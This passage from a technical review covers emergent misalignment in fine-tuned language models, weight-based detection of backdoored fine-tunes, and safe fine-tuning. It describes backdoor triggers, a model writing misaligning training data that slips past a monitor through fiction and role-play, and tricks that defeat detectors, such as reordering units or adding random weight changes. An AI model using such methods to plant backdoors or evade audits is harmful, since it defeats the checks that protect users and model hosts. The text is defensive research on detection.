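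Nadaf also added the main persona direction to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful training. Adding it at 20% of a typical activation's length made 5.6% of answers misaligned. The rate rose to 19.8% at 25% and to 45.4% at 30%, well above the fine-tuned model's rate. Random directions added at the same strengths produced no misaligned answers. At strengths of 50% or more, the model mostly produced incoherent text.

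As expected, amplifying a direction associated with reckless speakers produces reckless answers. But a direction found with questions about four subjects also affected answers on other subjects, so the model must represent recklessness fairly generally. This doesn't show that fine-tuning produces misalignment in the same way. Removing the persona directions from the fine-tuned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment, so the rest may depend on other directions.

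Drake and Eberstadt found a weaker effect when they transplanted a persona direction between two Qwen models that shared only their pretraining. The transplanted direction made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

### The gap between activations and weights

Although the persona directions are important, fine-tuning can misalign a model without writing them into the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf removed the directions from the gradient at every step, so that updates to those matrices couldn't point along them. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the filter, and learned the financial task about equally well.

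This is possible because later layers transform what earlier layers add. Suppose an activation has two components, (p, q), where p is the persona component, and a later layer that training doesn't change adds 2q to p. An update to an early layer that adds (0, 1) has no persona component, so the gradient filter doesn't change it. After the later layer, the change is (2, 1), so the persona component has risen by 2. Removing the persona component from the activation after that layer would set p to zero, whatever its source.

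A weight update therefore doesn't have to resemble the activation direction it produces. Soligo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a rank-one adapter. The vector the adapter wrote had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer, but their effects on later layers had a similarity of 0.42. Nadaf didn't trace the persona's activation back through the layers in between, which we would need to do to find the weights that control it. One way to trace it is to compute the gradient of the persona component with respect to each weight.

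The weights still matter. In another run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions. The misalignment rate fell to 11.5%, and in-character answers on the financial task fell from 80.1% to 50.7%, so updates along these directions can still produce some of the behaviour. Blocking a different set of directions, taken from the updates of misaligned models, also reduced the preference for misaligned answers. The mistaken assumption was that a direction in the activations can be copied straight into the weights.

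### Convergence across fine-tunes

Three published versions of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model changed in similar ways, though one was trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. Nadaf compared how training had shifted their activations and found an average similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random adapters. Training on one subject also made misaligned answers on another more likely. Financial training raised the log-probability margin in favor of misaligned answers by 51 on medical questions, and medical training raised it by 11 on financial questions.

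Random adapters are again a weak baseline, because all three datasets consist of short, confident advice and the models could have converged partly on that style. A comparison with models trained on good advice in the same format would show how much of the 0.90 comes from the harmful content.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for convergence in individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of bad advice. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved a later layer's activation towards a misalignment direction.

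Of the 368 heads they tested, three appeared in the top five for all three models. Three random selections of five heads would almost never have three in common. The researchers then replaced the output of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
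| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another restored 59% to 119% of their effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

These results support a shared mechanism, but the test used only nine questions. The three misalignment directions also came from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, and this shared source probably made the lists of heads more alike. The accumulation account could also explain the shared heads if they influence advice on every subject.

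### Steep directions, not flat ones

Misalignment may be so easy to reach because the persona directions are flat, meaning that training can move the weights far along them while barely changing the model's ordinary predictions. Nadaf regards this flatness as a prediction of the strongest version of the inference account.

To test it, Nadaf took eight weight directions from the updates of the three published misaligned models and moved the original model along each. The loss was the divergence between the moved model's predictions and the original's, which is zero at the start and grows roughly as

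c·ε^β

where ε is the distance moved. With β = 2, the usual case, doubling the distance multiplies the loss by 4. With β = 4, it multiplies the loss by 16, and the surface is much flatter near the start. Nadaf measured 2.001 for the misalignment directions and 2.002 for random ones, so they aren't flat in this sense.

They are steeper than random directions. Their total curvature was 6.9 times as high and was concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio measures this concentration. If the curvatures are e₁ to e₈, it is

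(e₁ + … + e₈)² / (e₁² + … + e₈²)

which is 8 if all the curvatures are equal and 1 if a single direction has all of it. It was 3.55 for the misalignment directions and 7.12 for the random ones.

High curvature helps explain how a small update can have broad effects, but it may have nothing to do with misalignment. The eight directions came from real training, and updates from harmless training would probably also have higher curvature than random ones. Nadaf didn't run that comparison, or measure how closely these weight directions relate to the persona subspace in the activations.

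### Four subjects at once

The two accounts differ most clearly on what should happen when the same amount of bad data is spread over more subjects. If the data is evidence about an author, bad answers on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same number of bad answers on one. Nadaf argues that if misalignment is only an accumulation of side effects, training on four subjects together should have no more effect than adding up four separate updates.

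Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice, totalling about 230,000 tokens. He also trained four separate adapters, each on a quarter of that amount, and merged them by adding their updates. Nadaf trained a third model on a harmless mixture of the same size. The table shows how much each model's average log-probability rose for fixed sets of misaligned and aligned answers. The margin is the difference between the two increases.

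| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad subjects, trained together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four bad subjects, merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Four harmless subjects, trained together | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training raised the probability of misaligned answers by about 13 more than merging did. But it also made the aligned answers more likely, so its full margin was about 9 lower than merging's.

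Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data over more subjects increases misalignment, based on the log-probability of misaligned answers, the main measure chosen in advance. The full margin is arguably a better measure, because even harmless training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2. Most of the rise in that log-probability is therefore unrelated to misalignment. One possible reason is that misaligned models wrote both sets of answers, and fine-tuning on similar text could make their shared style more likely. Even on Nadaf's preferred measure, joint training produced a gain much smaller than 47, the threshold Nadaf had set beforehand for a meaningful effect.

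The judged answers don't establish whether variety in the training data increases misalignment. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, while the single-subject models averaged 15.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained on only code and financial advice reached 41.0%, higher than the four-subject model. Bad content clearly matters more than variety, since the harmless mixture produced misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time.

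A merge also only approximates what the accumulation account predicts. In joint training, the optimiser can adjust to interference between the datasets, so joint training could score higher than a merge even if the model infers nothing about an author. The harmless mixture partly answers this objection, because the optimiser could adjust in the same way there, and the bad mixture still exceeded it on both measures.

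### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of training methods suggests the data alone doesn't determine whether a model shifts towards the persona. They built a persona direction from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then compared it with the overall shift from training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The cosine similarity was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. For full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the model shifted away from the persona, and the fully fine-tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers.

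The movement away from the persona direction seems to come from full fine-tuning itself, because the similarity over four runs averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. With LoRA the data did matter, and secure code gave a similarity of about zero. The positive figures for LoRA are somewhat circular, since the persona direction came from LoRA-trained models, but this doesn't affect the comparison with secure code.

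The same measurements are evidence against a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning erodes alignment and returns the model to its pretrained behaviour. All the instruction-tuned models moved strongly towards the base model, with similarities of about 0.75 to 0.80, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code and with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Only the model trained with LoRA on insecure code became noticeably misaligned. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned models and their pretrained versions on each question, and found an average correlation of about 0.3. Pretrained behaviour therefore explains only about a tenth of the variation in the misaligned models' scores across questions.

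Drake and Eberstadt propose that the persona is a shortcut for lowering the loss. Moving the original model's activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, as if the model had learned the coding task in a way that no longer relied on the persona. But in the original model the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit has little to do with the code being insecure.

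The shortcut account has to allow for full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which did cause broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this data is already close to the persona, so learning the task leads there even when the model has plenty of capacity. Across four datasets, the size of the slope after full fine-tuning put the misalignment rates in the right order:

| Training data | Size of slope | Misaligned answers |
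|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky finance | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

This order did not match how harmful the training answers looked. Sports advice had the highest rating for explicit harm but caused less misalignment than financial or medical advice. Four points can fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and most of these results come from single training runs. The direct measure of distance from the persona was too weak to test the account properly.

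In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona vector from the activations of a 7-billion-weight model throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while subtracting random vectors lowered it slightly. They suggest that the weights changed to compensate for the subtraction. If the training data favours a persona component of 3 and the intervention subtracts 2, the weights learn to produce 5, and the full 5 remains when the subtraction stops. Nadaf's projection instead removes the component entirely, whatever the weights produce, so making it larger would not lower the training loss.

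### One direction or several

Fine-tuned models can behave similarly without sharing a single misalignment direction. Some of the evidence for a shared direction comes from transfer between fine-tunes. Soligo and colleagues found a direction in a model fine-tuned on medical advice and removed it from a model trained on extreme sports advice. The sports model's misalignment rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%.

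The misalignment direction doesn't always transfer between datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that the bad medical, financial and sports datasets have very similar directions, but that this similarity doesn't extend to other datasets. In a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model increased it. Drake and Eberstadt also found that removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing the code direction didn't reduce it.

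Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure similarity. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated difference vectors look alike. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-weight models, the financial and sports directions had a cosine similarity of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it. The code and medical directions had the highest whitened similarity, at 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Nadaf's figure of 0.90 isn't whitened, so some of that convergence may come from the uneven variation in the activations.

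In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared directions from six versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found three groups. The directions from the two medical models had a similarity of 0.853, and those from the financial and sports models had a similarity of 0.746. The third group contained a model trained on helpful but profane answers and another trained on malicious ones. The average directions of this group and the medical group were about 100° apart, and Hunter concludes that the mechanisms are independent.

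The evidence doesn't support complete independence. Hunter trained both models in the third group, so differences in training could account for some of the separation. The vectors also had effects across groups, with Hunter's 57 to 64% effective on the other researchers' models and those researchers' only 12 to 15% effective on Hunter's. Two directions can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and still have similar effects in later layers, as with the rank-one adapter.

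The behaviour also varies between fine-tunes. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in how often they show each of the eight behaviours in their benchmark. A family of partly related directions would explain this better than a single direction that training strengthens or weakens.

### Evidence from other model families

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models. Nadaf used one with 14 billion weights, the shared heads come from a 3-billion-weight version, and most of Drake and Eberstadt's results come from the 32-billion-weight one. Even within this family, low-rank training on insecure code caused far more misalignment at 32 billion weights than at 7 or 14 billion. Drake and Eberstadt also trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, which roughly doubled how often it wrote insecure code but raised its rate of misaligned answers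 only from 0.5% to 1.7%. They also cite work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, though it did not misalign their own Qwen model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, training two Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that in all four models the harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusals and the assistant's identity.

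Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 promising features per model and added each one to the activations of models trained on good advice. About a fifth of them caused misalignment. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature for harmful jailbreak personas, made 62% of answers misaligned. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect. In Gemma 2, three features each produced a different kind of misalignment, including declarations of absolute power and rigid views about the sexes. Persona-like features therefore aren't limited to Qwen, and a single model can have several. But how much a feature changed during training didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause, so these experiments are better evidence of what the features can do than of their role in fine-tuning.

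Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. This fits the inference account if the assistant's own behavior is what matters, since a story about a villain is poor evidence about an assistant's character. But the two kinds of text also differ in format and phrasing, and either could be responsible.

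## Detecting a harmful fine-tune from its weights

People who download a fine-tuned model get its weights, but often not the data used to fine-tune it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. If harmful fine-tuning changes the weights in a recognisable pattern, anyone who has the original model could subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's and look for that pattern.

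### What other checks miss

The usual check, running the model on test questions, fails when the harmful behaviour depends on something the tester doesn't know to include. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or topic. A backdoored model can refuse every request in a safety test, then comply when a request contains a made-up word such as "BadMagic". Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that backdoors can survive standard safety training. Triggers can also arise by accident, as in the GPT-4.1 model that gave misaligned answers mainly to questions worded like its training prompts.

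A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, but harmful data can look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed one of Anthropic's Claude models to write data that would misalign a small research model and get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The result shows that such data exists, but not how often a real customer would manage to produce it.

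### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the weights to decide which activation directions to monitor while the model runs:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, and subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.
2. Find the 20 strongest output singular vectors of each difference.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each vector, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
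4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

If ordinary conversations range from −0.12 to 0.15 along one vector and a new prompt reaches 0.31, for example, the monitor flags the prompt.

The rank-one formula, ΔWx = σu(v·x), explains why this can work. A backdoor must respond strongly to its trigger and weakly to everything else, so v·x is large only for prompts that contain the trigger. The weight change therefore adds a large component along u, one of the monitored vectors, only for those prompts.

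The auditor doesn't need any examples of the trigger. In one backdoored model, a single vector from the weight difference separated triggered prompts from others without any triggered examples. The main directions of variation in the activations also separated them when the researchers included 313 triggered examples, but not when they included only ten.

The researchers tested nine set-ups, all on Llama-2-7B models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. These are five of them:

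| Training method | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Any of "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two rare words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | One rare string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

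The paper's headline detection rate of 93 to 100% holds for eight of the nine set-ups. The low end, 93.3%, is one set-up's average, which includes copies of the model saved before the backdoor had fully formed. From step 300 of training onwards, WeightWatch caught every triggered conversation in that set-up.

The exception is the LoRA model with three triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute its low detection rate to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three rare triggers, detection rose only to 69.7%, so common triggers can't be the whole explanation.

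The direction in which fine-tuning changed a prompt's activations was a much more reliable signal than the size of the change. On the five models with poisoned feedback, a comparison monitor that measured only size caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%.

Once a triggered prompt has widened a range in step 4, the next triggered prompt may fall inside it, so an operator has to act on the first alarm. The method also suits backdoors better than emergent misalignment. If a fine-tune changes the model on every prompt, its effects are already present in the ordinary conversations that set the ranges, so they don't fall outside those ranges later.

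### How many conversations the monitor needs

Zhong and Raghunathan also prove a limit on false alarms. Suppose that n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one vector, and another ordinary conversation arrives. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. The chance of a false alarm on that vector is therefore 2/n, and with t vectors the chance of at least one is no more than

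2t/n

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so with 40 vectors per layer, t is 1,280. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, we need 2 × 1,280/n = 0.01, so n = 256,000 conversations.

The researchers used only about 45,000 conversations, for which the formula allows a false-alarm rate above 5%, yet the measured rates were well below 1%. The bound is loose because it adds up the chances for all the vectors as if no conversation set a record on more than one. An unusual conversation probably sets records on many vectors at once. The tolerance of 0.01 also prevents tiny departures from raising alarms.

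The guarantee depends on future conversations resembling the earlier ones. If a service opens in a new country and users start writing in another language, false alarms could rise sharply. The proof also doesn't cover how many triggered prompts the monitor catches.

### Classifiers that never run the model

A site that hosts thousands of adapters may want to screen them without running any of them. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise an adapter in 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

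- the largest singular value
- the norm of the update
- the largest singular value as a share of their sum
- the entropy of the singular values, which is lower when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is higher when a few entries are extreme

To compute the entropy, we divide each singular value by the sum of all the singular values to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then calculate −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. An update with singular values of 6, 1 and 1 has a top share of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.74. An update with singular values of 3, 3 and 2 has a top share of 0.375 and an entropy of 1.08. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to have a higher top share and lower entropy, like the first example, because a simple link from a trigger to a response needs few directions.

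The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. Between 1 and 5% of the backdoored adapters' training examples contained a trigger. Each classifier then correctly labelled all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 backdoored.

The size of the update alone was a poor indicator of a backdoor. The researchers measured each statistic by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random backdoored adapter and a random clean one in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The update's norm averaged only 0.57 to 0.61 across the attention matrices, while the share of the largest singular value averaged 0.75 to 0.83. Kurtosis reached 0.98 in Llama but was lower in the other two models.

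This is an impressive result for such a simple classifier, but the new backdoored adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set. The test therefore doesn't show how well the classifiers would recognise other attacks. It also included only 50 clean adapters, which is a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 50.

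Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether similar statistics could identify what an adapter had learned. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including four left over from an earlier project. Some came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Paul inverted the preferences, so that the model learned to prefer the worse answer:

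| Adapter | How Paul made it | Number | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Imitating good answers | 10 | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO | 8 | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO | 6 | 15.3% |
| Steering | Writing activation differences into the weights, with no training | 10 | Not meaningful |

A classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from altered ones, but the test set had only 11 adapters. The healthy adapters were trained by imitation and the altered ones by other methods, so the classifier may have detected the training method instead of the harm.

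The comparison between the two kinds of DPO adapter avoids this problem because both kinds were trained with the same method and settings. The separation was again perfect, but the test set had only five adapters, three of one kind and two of the other, and a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Adapters of the same kind also differed mainly in how long they were trained, so those in the test set were probably very similar to those in the training set.

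The classifier failed completely on steering adapters, which were made with a different method. After training on DPO and healthy adapters, it scored every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00), even though the steering adapters had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write coherent text. Steering adapters are an unusual test case, but the failure shows that a healthy score may mean only that an adapter doesn't resemble the harmful ones in the training set.

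Paul also compared the classifier's scores with how often the model complied with harmful requests, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters. Much of this could come from differences between the groups, since the healthy adapters had both low scores and low compliance. The classifier had probably also been trained on most of the 24. A more convincing test would use one training method for both harmless and harmful data, then measure the correlation on adapters that weren't used to train the classifier. The Overlap Score from the research on curvature also rates an update before anyone tests the model, but it didn't clearly track harm under LoRA.

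### Turning a difference into words

A classifier's score doesn't tell an auditor what a fine-tune does. Some methods instead translate the difference between two models into words.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* takes the average shift that fine-tuning causes in activations on ordinary web text and finds the words that this shift makes more likely. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

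The researchers gave these words to an agent based on GPT-5, along with text that the fine-tuned model wrote when they amplified the shift. The agent could also question both versions of the model. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as an agent that could only ask questions, and did over 30 times better on specific details. For the financial model, it correctly reported a bias towards risky, high-return strategies.

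The researchers warn that their test models may be unrealistically easy to read, because each was fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. Since mixing in ordinary web text greatly reduces the shift, a model fine-tuned for several purposes would probably be harder to read, even without any attempt to hide its training. The words can also identify a subject without showing whether the training was harmful. A model trained on sound financial advice might well produce "stocks" and "investments" too.

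Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this method with others on the same set of backdoored Qwen3.5-4B models. To read the weights, they translated the strongest output directions of each weight update into words. They corrected for later layers with a matrix that estimates their average effect on a direction. They scored each method by how highly it ranked a word that described the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales.

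The correction improved the ranking in all 12 settings, and in 11 of them the weight-based method then placed a suitable word among its top ten. But comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method on backdoors that nobody had tried to conceal. The scoring also requires the researchers to know the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to pick it out from lists for every layer.

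Other work looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the weights alone to score every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. The models were small, with a few hundred million weights each.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar search and, for each backdoor, trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the control. The search therefore finds tokens the model has learned to detect, whether or not they cause harmful behavior. A suspicious token is still useful, because the auditor can put it in a prompt and see how the model responds.

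Capable language models can now inspect weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave models the weights of small language models as plain text and didn't let them run code. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in all ten attempts to pick out a model poisoned during its original training, and in seven of ten when the poisoning came from later fine-tuning. In a harder task, an agent compared pairs of adapters with different personas. It never worked out what the malicious adapters did, and relied on clues such as which layers had changed most.

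### Comparing many updates

An auditor with many fine-tunes of one model can also learn from how they differ. A probe multiplies a weight matrix by a few learned vectors, and a small network uses the results to predict something about the model, such as which kinds of image it was trained on. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the probe the update instead of the full weights, which they call displacement probing. The starting weights are the same in every fine-tune, so they can't help tell the fine-tunes apart.

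This raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8% for one family of image models but left it at 77.9% for another. The researchers then let the probe learn what to subtract, starting from the average of the fine-tuned weights, and accuracy rose to 97.3% and 79.1%. They tested only image classifiers and adapters for an image generator, and the task was to identify training data, so it is still unknown whether the method can recognise harmful language models.

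Similarities between fine-tunes can also help detect a harmful trait. A company that generates several training datasets with one model might worry that the model has an unwanted trait, which could spread to other models through subliminal learning. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for such a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and compare the weight updates. They assume that the trait contributes about equally to every update, while the contribution of a skill such as coding depends on the dataset.

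Suppose that four updates have these components along a trait direction and a skill direction:

| Update | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |

The mean update, (1, 4), points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each mean by its variance gives (100, 1), which points almost entirely towards the trait. In a real model, the directions aren't known in advance, so Egan and colleagues multiply the mean update by the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances. If S is that matrix and Δ̄ is the mean update, the estimated direction is

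S⁻¹Δ̄

scaled to length one.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with preferences for particular animals, using seven new kinds of training task. When they amplified the estimated direction, the model mentioned the animal in reply to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and had almost no effect on the tasks.

The calculation always produces a direction, even if there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues therefore present the method as a screening tool and recommend amplifying the direction to see what it does. A consistent writing style could also produce a stable component in every update, and the method could not distinguish the style from a trait. The method is more useful to a developer than to a hosting site because it requires several datasets from the same source.

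Combining this approach with Shin and colleagues' learned reference can hide a harmful component that every fine-tune in a collection shares, because subtracting the fine-tunes' average removes that component from all of them.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags, if few of them are harmful. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a site hosts 100,000 fine-tunes, of which 500 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

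| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 1,470 flagged models, or 32%, are harmful. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.48% for half of the flagged models to be harmful.

Testing a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless models hides this problem. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' results are compatible with a false-alarm rate from zero to nearly 6%. In the example, a rate of 6% would produce 5,970 false flags. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.1% would take thousands of harmless adapters, preferably ones that real users uploaded for many different purposes.

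A flag can still be useful if it leads to a second test. If that test had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would leave 451 harmful models and ten harmless ones flagged. But two tests based on the same update would probably make some of the same mistakes. Behavioural tests of the flagged models should work better as the second step, especially if the weight-based test suggests a trigger to try.

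WeightWatch's false alarm rate is per conversation, so it requires a separate calculation. At 0.5%, a service that handles a million conversations a day would get about 5,000 false alarms, even if its model had no backdoor.

### When the original model is unknown

Most of these methods begin by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. A LoRA adapter already is this difference, but someone who merges it and uploads the whole model doesn't have to say which model they started from. Subtracting the wrong model's weights adds the difference between that model and the real original to the result, and this difference could easily be larger than the change from fine-tuning.

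Zhong and Raghunathan also applied WeightWatch to the full fine-tuned weights, without subtracting the base model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. The strongest directions of a full weight matrix mostly reflect pretraining, so a small update may not appear among them.

Shin and colleagues' learned reference uses related models in place of the original weights. They suggest grouping models by the distance between their weights if the models' origins are unknown. Their method requires a collection of fine-tunes from the same starting point, which a large hosting site may have but a single user won't. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, train a new adapter towards each possible output and look for one that needs an unusually small update. This avoids comparing models, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

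### When the uploader adapts

Someone who knows how a detector works can change the weights to evade it. For example, they can reorder the model's internal units without changing its behaviour. The units then no longer line up with those of the original model, so subtracting the original weights gives a large, meaningless difference. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this would defeat WeightWatch. They note that the unusually large norm of the difference would reveal the tampering, but not what the uploader was hiding.

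Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed that reordering units hides a backdoor from their weight-based methods. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also hides it, because their method for finding the behaviour examines the matrices that write to the stream. WeightWatch examines those matrices too, so it would have no vectors to monitor. Someone can train only the reading matrices without any intent to deceive. Paul's adapters, for example, changed only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, both of which read from the stream.

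Neither trick hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs, but a different one worked against them. The researchers penalized the model during fine-tuning for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger. This removed most of the trace on ordinary text, the only text these methods are applied to, but the corrected weight-based method was mostly unaffected. No single method in the study withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would need at least one method that examines weights and one that compares activations or outputs. An uploader could still try to defeat both at once.

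Classifiers based on summary statistics may be easier to fool. Models tolerate large changes in random directions, so an uploader could add random components to an update, changing its norm, rank and entropy with little effect on the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their detector, and their main test doesn't include this kind of evasion.

Khilar's experiments suggest that such tricks can be easy. An attacker who knew which layers the search examined could leave them out of the training and fill them with random changes of a realistic size. The search then recovered none of the triggers in 16 backdoored models. The backdoor still worked every time in all eight of the models filled with random changes.

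In each of eight other models, which Khilar had trained with a penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the search examined, but some other token scored higher elsewhere, so it topped the combined list instead. Reporting the top token from each place separately would recover the trigger, but the auditor would also have to test many tokens that aren't triggers.

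## Keeping a model safe while it is fine-tuned

A company that runs the fine-tuning has more options than an auditor who sees only the finished weights. It can restrict how the weights move, add a term to the loss, change the training data, or repair the model afterwards. All these defences depend on whoever controls the training wanting the model to stay safe.

### Restricting the direction of the update

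Safe LoRA corrects the update only after training, using the difference between the aligned model and its base model. Yang and colleagues apply a similar restriction during training. Their method, AsFT, minimises

task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where C keeps the part of the update that lies along the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 1,000 examples, of which between 0 and 20% were harmful. These are the averages over five such mixtures:

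| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.5% | 83.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 6.8% | 81.0% |
| AsFT | 4.1% | 83.8% |

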